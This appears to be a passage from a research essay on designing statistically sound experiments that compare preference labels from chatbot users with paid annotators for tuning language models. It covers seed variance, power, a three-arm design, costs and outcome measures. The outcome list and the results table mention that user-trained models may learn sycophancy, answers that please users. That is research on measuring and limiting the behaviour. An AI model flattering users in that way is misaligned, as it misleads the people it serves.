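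So far the two models have been fixed. But retraining one of them on the same labels with a different random seed, which sets things like the order of the training examples, would produce a slightly different model. The observed win rate therefore depends partly on luck in training. Adding test prompts would measure the win rate between these two models more precisely, but it wouldn't remove that luck. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, treats training seeds as its units of replication because 200 test questions don't provide 200 independent training runs.

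This luck can be larger than the effects researchers are trying to measure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train models to reason in Greek, and spent several weeks building new training sets to improve the scores. They then repeated one configuration with three seeds and got 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-item test. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured. By their calculation, detecting a 6.3-point difference with 90% power would take about 11 runs per condition, and a 3.2-point difference would take about 40. Because only one of the three scores was low, they suspect an occasional failure rather than ordinary variation between runs.

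Preference tuning looks steadier, though the evidence comes from a few runs at a time. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), the standard deviation of the AlpacaEval 2 win rate over three seeds was 1.4 points for one tuning method and 0.5 for another. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes its preference tuning as highly stable across repeated runs, although one measure of its reward models varied a good deal. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the gains from a new method were 10 to 15 times the standard deviation between runs, which is large enough for a few runs to detect.

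An average can hide variation between runs. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two models tuned with KTO on the same preference data scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, but 35.0% and 41.5% on problems involving four events. Harmfulness scores can also vary with the random seed. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same data scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

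To see what this does to the 500-prompt study, let s be the standard deviation of the true win rate when the group retrains both models, and m the number of pairs it trains. The standard error becomes roughly

√(0.25/n + s²/m).

If scores from each source vary between runs by 1.4 points, the difference between them varies by about 2 points, so s = 2 is a plausible value for illustration. The table shows the effect when the group trains one model on each source. The last column assumes no true difference between the sources and that the group ignores variation between runs when it tests for significance.

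| Test prompts | Standard error (points) | Power to detect 53% | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.0 | 17% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 31% | 63% |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 32% | nearly 100% |

A very large test set can therefore make a single pair of runs misleading, because the group would detect a real difference between the two models and wrongly attribute it to the labels. Training four pairs would raise the power with unlimited prompts to about 85% if the group already knew s. The power would be lower if the group had to estimate s from the same few runs.

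A study needs enough prompts as well as enough training runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that repeated runs on one set of prompts can't show how much the result would change with different prompts.

### An interval from five runs

Liu and colleagues trained each of their models five times. Vicuna scored 28.90 ± 3.38 on 500 WildBench questions when trained to imitate new answers to random Chatbot Arena conversations, and 28.65 ± 1.9 when trained to imitate new answers to arena conversations in which a program had detected a complaint. The 0.25-point difference is much smaller than either margin, so it reveals little about whether one way of selecting conversations works better. The study would face the same problem if it had compared users with annotators and found a difference this small.

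Liu and colleagues don't define the ± figures in their table of results, and they call them variances in the accompanying text, but the p-values in their appendix suggest that the figures are standard deviations. For this comparison, the appendix gives p = 0.446. An ordinary one-sided test gives 0.44 if the figures are standard deviations, 0.41 if they are variances and 0.48 if they are standard errors. Another comparison in the same table, with a reported p-value of 0.0126, also fits standard deviations.

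The difference is 0.25 points, and its standard error is

√(3.38²/5 + 1.9²/5) = 1.73.

The multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.31 instead of 1.96 because the spread is estimated from so few runs. The interval is 0.25 ± 4.0, or about −3.75 to +4.25.

Vicuna scored 26.0 before any of this training, so imitating GPT-4o-mini's answers raised its score by only about 3 points. The interval includes differences larger than that entire gain. To detect a 2-point difference with 80% power, Liu and colleagues would have needed about 30 runs per condition. The interval also reflects only variation between runs on the same 500 questions, and would be wider if it accounted for the choice of questions.

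### Other ways to miss a difference

Sometimes a study has too few labels to change the model much. If a group tunes two copies of a model lightly, each on a few hundred pairs, both may still answer most prompts as the original did. Suppose the labels affect answers on 20% of prompts, and the model trained on user data wins 60% of those. On the rest, the judge picks each model half the time. The overall win rate is then 52%, which takes 4,900 prompts to detect. Comparing each tuned model with the original would show whether the training had any effect. If neither beats the original, the study provides little evidence about which labels are better.

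An LLM judge can also make the difference look smaller. If its attentiveness is 0.5, a true win rate of 53% appears as 51.5%, and the group needs about 8,700 prompts to detect it instead of 2,200. Running the judge again can average out some of the randomness, but not errors the judge makes consistently. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, the judge often preferred an answer that still contained the error.

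A test can also miss real differences even when its judge scores consistently. In *SGDPO* (2025), repeated GPT scoring of identical answers gave fairly stable results on MT-Bench and noisier ones on AlpacaEval 2. Yet *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (2025) considers MT-Bench less useful than AlpacaEval 2 for separating tuning methods, because it is small and scores each answer by itself. Changing the judge can even alter the overall conclusion. *LSC-DPO* (2026) used Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, to score a set of published preference-tuned models that had looked good on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. All of them did worse than the version without preference tuning.

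Effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If users' labels produce a model that wins 56% of the time on personal writing and loses 56% of the time on factual questions, a test with equal numbers of each will give 50%. Adding more prompts in the same mix would only make the 50% look more certain. Liu and colleagues' results include a real example, though between base models rather than tasks. On MT-Bench, choosing arena conversations with a complaint instead of random ones raised Vicuna's score by 0.16 and lowered Mistral's by 0.15. Both changes were statistically significant, but their average is almost zero.

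Finally, the group may have chosen a dataset size near the one at which the two sources perform equally well, which was 357 labels in the toy case with noisy users and biased annotators. Even a perfectly precise study would find no difference at that size.

### Small positive results exaggerate

Low power also distorts the results that do reach significance. With 500 prompts, the user-trained model must win on at least 54.4% of them for its lead to be statistically significant. If its true win rate is 53%, every study that correctly finds it better will overstate its lead. The average win rate in those studies would be about 55.7%, a lead of 5.7 points over an even split when the true lead is 3.

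The problem gets worse as the true difference shrinks. If the true rate is 51%, only 7% of studies will find a significant difference, and about one in nine of those will find that the user-trained model is worse. Card and colleagues warn that errors in size and direction can distort a whole literature if researchers publish only their significant findings. In their survey, smaller studies tended to report slightly larger effects, but the pattern was weak and could have been due to chance.

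A single significant result is still stronger evidence for a difference than a single null result is against one. With 500 prompts, a significant result is about five times as likely if the true win rate is 53% as it is if the models are equally good. But this holds only if the group made one comparison and would have reported it whatever the outcome. A group that tries five independent benchmarks has a 23% chance of finding at least one significant difference even if the models are equally good. Variation between training runs makes false positives even more likely.

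The same caution applies to differences between published benchmark scores. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports standard errors of about 0.6 to 1.8 points for tuned models' AlpacaEval 2 win rates. If two scores each have an independent standard error of 1 point, they must differ by about 2.8 points for the difference to be statistically significant. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, Phi 3 scored 2.4 points higher on the same benchmark when trained on user feedback than when trained on UltraFeedback. The threshold might be somewhat lower than 2.8 there because both versions answered the same prompts, but variation between training runs would raise it.

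## How a larger comparison would have to be designed

Even a large study wouldn't be a fair comparison if it simply compared models trained on a chatbot's user data with models trained on ordinary crowdsourced labels, because the prompts, the judges, their motives, the answers and the form of the signal would all differ. An experiment with three arms, each using a different set of preference data to train otherwise identical models, can change these a few at a time.

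- **Arm A:** users of a chatbot choose between two answers to their own prompts.
- **Arm B:** paid annotators judge the same prompts and the same pairs of answers.
- **Arm C:** paid annotators write prompts of their own and choose between two answers from the same models.

Every arm of the comparison records the same kind of feedback, a choice between two answers. Studying thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, edits and follow-up messages would require a separate experiment.

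### What each contrast leaves mixed

Arms A and B share their prompts and answers, so a difference between the resulting models must come from the judges. Numaya and colleagues compared users' and outsiders' ratings in this way on 96 conversations, but trained no models. In HelpSteer3-Preference, paid annotators judged answers to real users' prompts, as in arm B, but there were no ratings from the users themselves to serve as arm A.

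However, users differ from annotators in several ways at once. The job applicant knows her own situation and needs a letter that works, while the annotator has neither that knowledge nor that motive. Two small additions would help to separate the effects of knowledge and motive. The researchers could ask a random share of users to write a sentence about what they want, then show those sentences to a second group of annotators. If this group's choices are closer to the users' choices than the first group's were, missing context explains part of the gap. The researchers could also pay a random share of users to compare the answers carefully, and see how much this changes their choices.

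The two groups may also differ demographically. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* found that annotators identified a writer's emotions better when they were demographically similar to the writer. Arm B's annotators should therefore come from the same countries and age groups as the chatbot's users, or the comparison will partly measure demographic differences.

The instructions given to annotators also matter. Zhang and colleagues asked annotators for their own opinions, but note that preference data often relies on an external rubric instead. Arm B would be most useful to a developer choosing between sources if its annotators followed the guidelines that developers normally write. A smaller variant could ask annotators to predict the user's choice.

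Arms B and C use different prompts, but they also differ in that arm C's annotators wrote the prompts themselves and know what they meant by them. The researchers can separate these two effects by having other annotators label arm C's pairs as well. Comparing the new labels with arm B's shows the effect of the prompts and their answers, since neither group of annotators wrote the prompts it judged. Comparing the new labels with arm C's original ones shows the effect of judging one's own prompt when everyone is paid.

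Some prompts also produce pairs that are easier to judge. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), the share of correct labels depends on the annotator's ability multiplied by how widely the answers vary in quality. Labels are right about 73% of the time when a measure combining the two equals 2, and 84% when it equals 10. If annotators mostly ask simple questions that every model answers well, arm C's labels will be noisier than arm B's even with equally able annotators. Measuring how often two annotators agree in each arm would show whether this had happened.

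### Which answers people see

Every arm should draw its answers from the same varied pool of models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied data in which the same two models write every pair and the larger model's answer always counts as the better one. Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in a share p₁ of its answers and the smaller one in a share p₂. Someone who saw only the bullet points could then pick out the "better" answer with accuracy

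1/2 + |p₁ − p₂| / 2.

Suppose one model writes all the preferred answers and uses bullet points in 80% of them, while another writes all the rejected answers and uses them in 30%. Picking the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, then finds the preferred answer 75% of the time. More pairs from the same two models don't bring this closer to 50%, and a model trained on them can learn to use bullet points rather than to answer well. Curci and colleagues tuned a small OLMo 2 model on a dataset in which many models wrote the answers and an LLM judged them, and its average over four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points. When the answers came from single pairs of models, the average fell by 0.1 points. Part of that gap may be due to the judge, though in further tests without a judge, adding more answering models still helped most of the tuned models.

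In the three-arm experiment, users and annotators judge the same answers, so a fixed pair of unequal models wouldn't favour either group. But if one model nearly always wins, both groups will choose its answers, and the models trained on their choices will learn its style. The researchers would then find little difference even if the groups' tastes differ. They can avoid this by drawing two models at random from a pool of similar strength and by asking for varied answers to some prompts. Including a small share of unequal pairs would still let them estimate users' attentiveness with Cai and Li's method.

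A larger comparison would do better to leave the answers' lengths alone, because one group may prefer longer answers and equal lengths would hide that. It should also shuffle the answers' positions and give every judge the same screen, with both answers complete from the start. Lambert notes that small changes to an interface have had little study, and that a fast reply can make a reasoning model seem less intelligent.

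The researchers can correct for style when they evaluate the models. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of large preference models, scores style and content separately by estimating how style features affect each comparison. Reporting results with and without such a correction would show how much of a model's lead comes from style.

Arms A and B automatically have the same mix of topics and languages, but arm C does not. This mix also changes over time. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the English share of Chatbot Arena prompts fell from over 80% in April 2023 to nearly 50% in January 2025. If researchers collected arm C a year after arm A, they would be comparing dates as well as sources, so all three arms should run in the same weeks. The researchers should then train on arm C twice, once as collected and once after selecting prompts to match arm A's topics and languages. If B's lead over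 C disappears after matching, a developer could get the same benefit by assigning topics to annotators.

### Judges, filters and duplicates

A user judges her own pair once, whereas a developer can pay several annotators to judge the same pair. If each annotator is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 84% of the time. Training arm B on these majority votes would therefore give it cleaner labels and three times as many judgements per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset in which two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair, and trained on one of the four labels, picked at random. Arm B should likewise train on one annotator's label per pair, with extra labels collected for a sample of pairs to measure agreement.

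The number of people matters as well as the number of labels, since reward models trained on a fixed amount of data did better when the data came from more users. Every arm should have the same cap of 50 labels per person. At that cap, a pool as large as HelpSteer3-Preference's 6,400 annotators could supply 320,000 labels. Users would probably reach the cap less often, so arm A would still have more people.

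Filtering can undo this matching. If the researchers drop careless users' choices from arm A, they should drop the same pairs from arm B. They also shouldn't remove pairs on which annotators disagree, because those may be the ones where the user's private reasons matter. Automatic filters add a third source of judgement. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used language models and reward models to help cut 40 million public preference pairs to 26 million. Such a filter favours whichever arm agrees with the labels used to build it. The main comparison should therefore use unfiltered labels, and a second one could give each arm the best filter available.

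The design also needs a rule on which tools annotators may use. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves, while those for HelpSteer3-Preference could not consult them at all. If arm B allows annotators to consult language models, some of its labels will partly reflect a language model's preferences.

People often send the same prompt more than once, and arena visitors repeat each other's prompts. Duplicates within an arm make its dataset effectively smaller than its label count, and duplicates shared between training and test data let a model score higher by memorising. The researchers should remove near-identical prompts before counting labels, and put all of a person's conversations in either the training set or the test set.

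### How far the model may move

All arms need the same training method, because the same data can have different effects under different methods, as arena votes did under DPO and PPO. Methods also differ in how much results vary between runs. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared five sequences of training stages on three models. DPO generally made results less sensitive to the random seed, but its effect on a later stage of reinforcement learning depended on the model and the measure. The main experiment could use DPO, and the largest dataset size could be repeated with a reward model and reinforcement learning.

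Models trained with the same β, the setting that penalises movement away from the starting model, can still move different distances from it. Suppose 90% of people prefer one answer to another. Fully attentive judges choose it 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 2.2 in the Bradley-Terry model. Judges with an attentiveness of 0.5 choose it 70% of the time, which corresponds to a difference of only 0.85. At the same β, their labels will change the model less. If users are the less attentive judges, the user-trained model could look safer just because training had moved it less.

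The researchers should therefore compare the arms in two ways. First, they should compare models at the same KL divergence from the starting model, to see which labels move it in a better direction. Then they should give each arm the β that works best on a separate set of prompts, which is closer to what a developer would do.

The allowed distance also has to suit the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule under which the improvement from preference data grows roughly as

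√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain. The natural logarithm of 5,000 is 8.5 and that of 320,000 is 12.7. Taken literally, the rule predicts that with K fixed at 5, a model would gain nothing from the extra 315,000 labels. An experiment with such a tight limit would give flat results in every arm, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that more data is useless.

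Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of three sizes. The rule accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. But the labels came from a large reward model rather than people, and the gains came from selecting or reweighting existing answers, without training a language model. The exact numbers may not carry over to users' choices. The rule also assumes that noise is unbiased, so a biased source could do worse than it predicts.

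### Equal labels or equal budgets

An experiment with equal numbers of user and annotator labels shows whether a user's choice is more useful for training a model than an annotator's. A developer deciding how to spend money needs to know which source produces the better model for the same cost, and the two comparisons could favor different sources.

If an annotator costs $30 an hour and judges 20 pairs in that time, each label costs $1.50. If a user's choice costs 5 cents, mainly for generating the second answer, $16,000 buys 320,000 user labels or about 10,700 annotator labels. With that many more labels, the user data could produce a better-aligned model even if each annotator label were much more useful.

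Real costs are more complicated. Pay for Zhang and colleagues' annotators varied with their country and education, and difficult pairs presumably take longer to label. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), which looks for the most useful pairs to label, assumes that cost rises in proportion to the number of pairs and acknowledges this as a limitation. The researchers should record hours as well as labels. They should also charge arm B for any early batches they discard, and arm A for any users who leave because the extra question annoys them. The cost of running the chatbot is harder to assign, because a company that already has one can ignore it but a university would have to include it.

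Much of the equal-budget comparison needs no extra training. Once the researchers have measured each arm's performance at several sizes, they can compare arm A at 320,000 labels with arm B at between 5,000 and 20,000. They should still add five arm B runs in which they spend the $16,000 as a sensible developer would, for example on fewer pairs with three judges each.

### Varying the scale

Suitable sizes would be 5,000, 20,000, 80,000 and 320,000 labels per arm. Under Aouad and colleagues' rule, each fourfold increase adds roughly the same gain if the allowed distance is large enough. With three arms and five runs per arm at each size, the researchers would train 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 models from each base model.

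Suppose the user-trained model's win rate against the annotator-trained one is 47%, 49%, 51% and 53% at the four sizes. A study with only 40,000 labels would find the two models about equal, but across the four sizes the user-trained model's win rate rises 2 points with each fourfold increase in labels. Three more fourfold increases would bring the total to about 20 million labels, closer to what a popular chatbot could collect. If the trend stayed linear, the win rate there would be 59%, although an extrapolation that long deserves little trust.

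The shape of the curves also helps explain any difference between the arms. As in the earlier toy case, noise should make the users' arm start behind and catch up, while bias should make it level off early or even get worse. A tight limit on how far training can move the model can also cause levelling off, so the researchers would need to loosen that limit before attributing the levelling off to bias in the users' data.

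Comparing the slopes of arms A and B makes good use of the runs because it draws on every size. Suppose benchmark scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Ignoring uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, five runs per arm would measure the difference between the arms at one size to within about 2 points. The 40 runs across both arms would measure how much that difference changes with each fourfold increase in size to within about 0.8 points.

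Whether five runs are enough depends on how much results vary between runs, which researchers seldom know in advance. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* reported a spread of only 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a spread of 4.4 points for their fine-tuning, but with three runs the 95% interval for that estimate ran from 2.3 to 27.7. Five runs would still leave a wide interval, but pooling the spread over all 12 combinations of arm and size would narrow it to about 0.8 to 1.25 times the estimate, if runs vary equally in all of them. The researchers should do a pilot and add runs if the spread is large.

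The five runs also have to capture how much the results depend on which people are in the data. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) trained five models on different random samples from one pool of documents, which showed how much the result depended on the sample. Here, each run should have its own random seed and sample of people. *ResponseRank* built its smaller training sets by adding one annotator's labels at a time, which keeps a realistic number of labels per person. At the largest size, five non-overlapping samples would require 1.6 million labels per arm, so the runs will probably have to share labels, and the spread of their results will understate the uncertainty.

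The comparison needs more than one model size because a small model may not be able to learn the difference between the two sources. On *WorldPM*'s tests of subjective preference, larger preference models did better, but more training data didn't help. An experiment on one small model could therefore produce curves that are flat only because the model is small. The base model's family can matter too, since Vicuna and Mistral gave opposite results. To save money, the researchers could run the full series on one model and only the 20,000- and 320,000-label sizes on a larger one, which would add 30 runs.

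### Outcomes that favour neither arm

No single test is neutral, because each resembles one of the arms in some way. The researchers need several outcomes, with different weaknesses.

- **New users' ratings.** People who supplied no training data bring their own tasks and compare answers from two arms' models, without knowing which is which. Where possible, the researchers ask again two weeks later. By then the applicant may know whether the letter got her an interview.
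- **Expert ratings.** Recruiters judge cover letters, clinicians judge health advice and programmers run the code. They have time to check, and don't come from the company that supplied arm B's annotators.
- **Factual accuracy.** The models answer questions with known answers, and automatic tests check their programs.
- **Sycophancy.** *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers rewrite each post so that the asker becomes "Person A", and a model judges both versions. If it is kinder to the asker in the first-person version, it is deferring to the user. The test doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answer.
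- **Safety.** The researchers count harmful requests that a model fulfils and harmless ones that it refuses, and report the two separately.

Using only one arm's judges would bias the result. Suppose the models from arms A and B are equally good, but each has learned quirks of its own judges that raise its win rate with them by 4 percentage points. The user-trained model then wins 54% of the time when users judge and 46% when annotators judge. With 5,000 prompts, either result would be highly significant but misleading. Averaging the two results gives 50%, and half the gap between them, 4 points, is the advantage a model gets from being judged by its own arm's judges. If the figures were 57% and 47%, the user-trained model would have a real lead of 2 points, and the advantage from familiar judges would be 5. This calculation assumes that the advantage from familiar judges is the same for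 both arms, which the expert ratings can partly check.

The choice of test prompts can cause the same bias, which may explain part of the improvement on arena prompts after training on arena conversations. Testing only on users' prompts would favor A and B over C, while testing only on annotators' prompts would favor C. Half the test prompts should come from each source, with results reported separately for each half.

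LLM judges are better suited to pilots than to the final comparison because they can miss what a user wanted. Scoring only the reward models, without using them to tune language models, would also weaken the experiment. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that improvements from about 80 to over 90 on the standard RewardBench test often brought no gains on other benchmarks.

Before training any models, the researchers should publish their main comparison, their rules for excluding data, how they will choose β, and the margin within which they will call two arms equivalent on each outcome. With five outcomes and several comparisons, they also need a correction for multiple tests. The analysts could work with arms labelled X, Y and Z until they finish the analysis.

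### Consent, willing users and access

Arm B requires strangers to read users' conversations. *WildChat* shows one way to ask permission. Zhao and colleagues asked visitors to agree to terms covering the collection, use and sharing of their data, and then to confirm that the data might be published. They used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details, but acknowledge that researchers might still link conversations from the same user. For arm B, it would be better to ask after the conversation, when users can see what they would be sharing.

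Requiring consent changes the sample, because people who discuss an illness or a divorce will probably refuse more often. The user's own judgement may matter most in those conversations. A and B would remain comparable if both used only shared conversations, but the result might not apply to private ones. A company could check this by training another version on choices from users who allow training but not human reading. Removing personal details also removes context. The models in both arms should train on the edited text, but the user will have judged the original. If a letter names a hospital, for example, the user will have judged it with the name and the annotator without it.

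Annotators also need protection from toxic content. At least one of two automatic classifiers flagged about 10% of user messages in *WildChat* as toxic, and Ziems and colleagues warn that prolonged exposure to such material can harm the mental health of people who do safety work. Annotators should be free to skip these conversations. The researchers would then have to drop the skipped pairs from arm A too, which would make the training data milder than real use.

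Users who volunteer feedback differ from those who don't, so the researchers should choose at random which conversations show two answers. Some users will still ignore the question. If only 20% respond, the researchers could offer a random tenth of users a reward for choosing, to try to raise that group's response rate to 60%. If the rewarded group's choices are similar to everyone else's, selection is probably a minor problem. If they differ, the reward may have attracted different people or changed how people choose. Paying some users only after they have chosen, as in the test of motive, would help to distinguish these two effects.

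Companies with popular chatbots could run arm A most easily. Even the public arena's data goes mostly to a few firms. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic received 62.8% of it, 68 times as much as the leading academic and non-profit laboratories combined. A company may not want to publish a result that reflects badly on its product, so outside researchers should hold the analysis plan and have the right to report the outcome.

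A university could attempt a smaller version. *WildChat*'s free chatbot gathered about 2.6 million exchanges in just under 13 months. At that rate, collecting 320,000 choices would require users to answer in one exchange in eight. If 30% of users responded when asked, the site would have to ask in 40% of exchanges, which would drive many people away. Collecting 80,000 choices would mean asking in 10% of exchanges, which seems feasible. The users would be an unusual group, though. Zhao and colleagues suspect that most of their users worked in or around computing, and that anonymity attracted people with toxic requests. Money would also be a constraint, since their GPT-4 service had to close for several months for lack of funds. At $1.50 a label, arms B and C would cost $960,000 at full size and $240,000 at 80,000 labels each.

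### What the possible results would mean

The table applies only if the intervals are narrow enough to support each result. "Equivalent" means the whole interval lies within the margin set beforehand.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| A beats B with both users and experts, and its lead grows with scale | Users' judgements contain useful information that annotators lack, and large deployed systems should benefit most |
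| A beats B with users but loses on expert ratings or sycophancy | Users' choices reward answers that please them, so a developer needs other signals to limit this |
| A trails B at 5,000 labels and leads at 320,000 | Users' choices are noisier but less biased, and small studies favour annotators |
| A leads at 5,000 labels and trails at 320,000 | Users' choices probably have a bias that more data reinforces |
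| A and B are equivalent, and both beat C | Real users' prompts matter more than who judges the answers, so annotators can do the judging |
| B and C are equivalent, and A differs from both | The judge matters more than the source of the prompts |
| B wins with equal labels, and A wins with equal budgets | Annotators' labels are better individually, but users' labels are the better purchase |
| All three are equivalent and beat the untuned model | The source makes little difference at these sizes, so cost and privacy can decide |
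| No arm beats the untuned model | The training or the tests failed, and the experiment doesn't show which labels are better |
| The result changes with the base model or its size | No general ranking of the sources exists, and developers need to test on models like their own |
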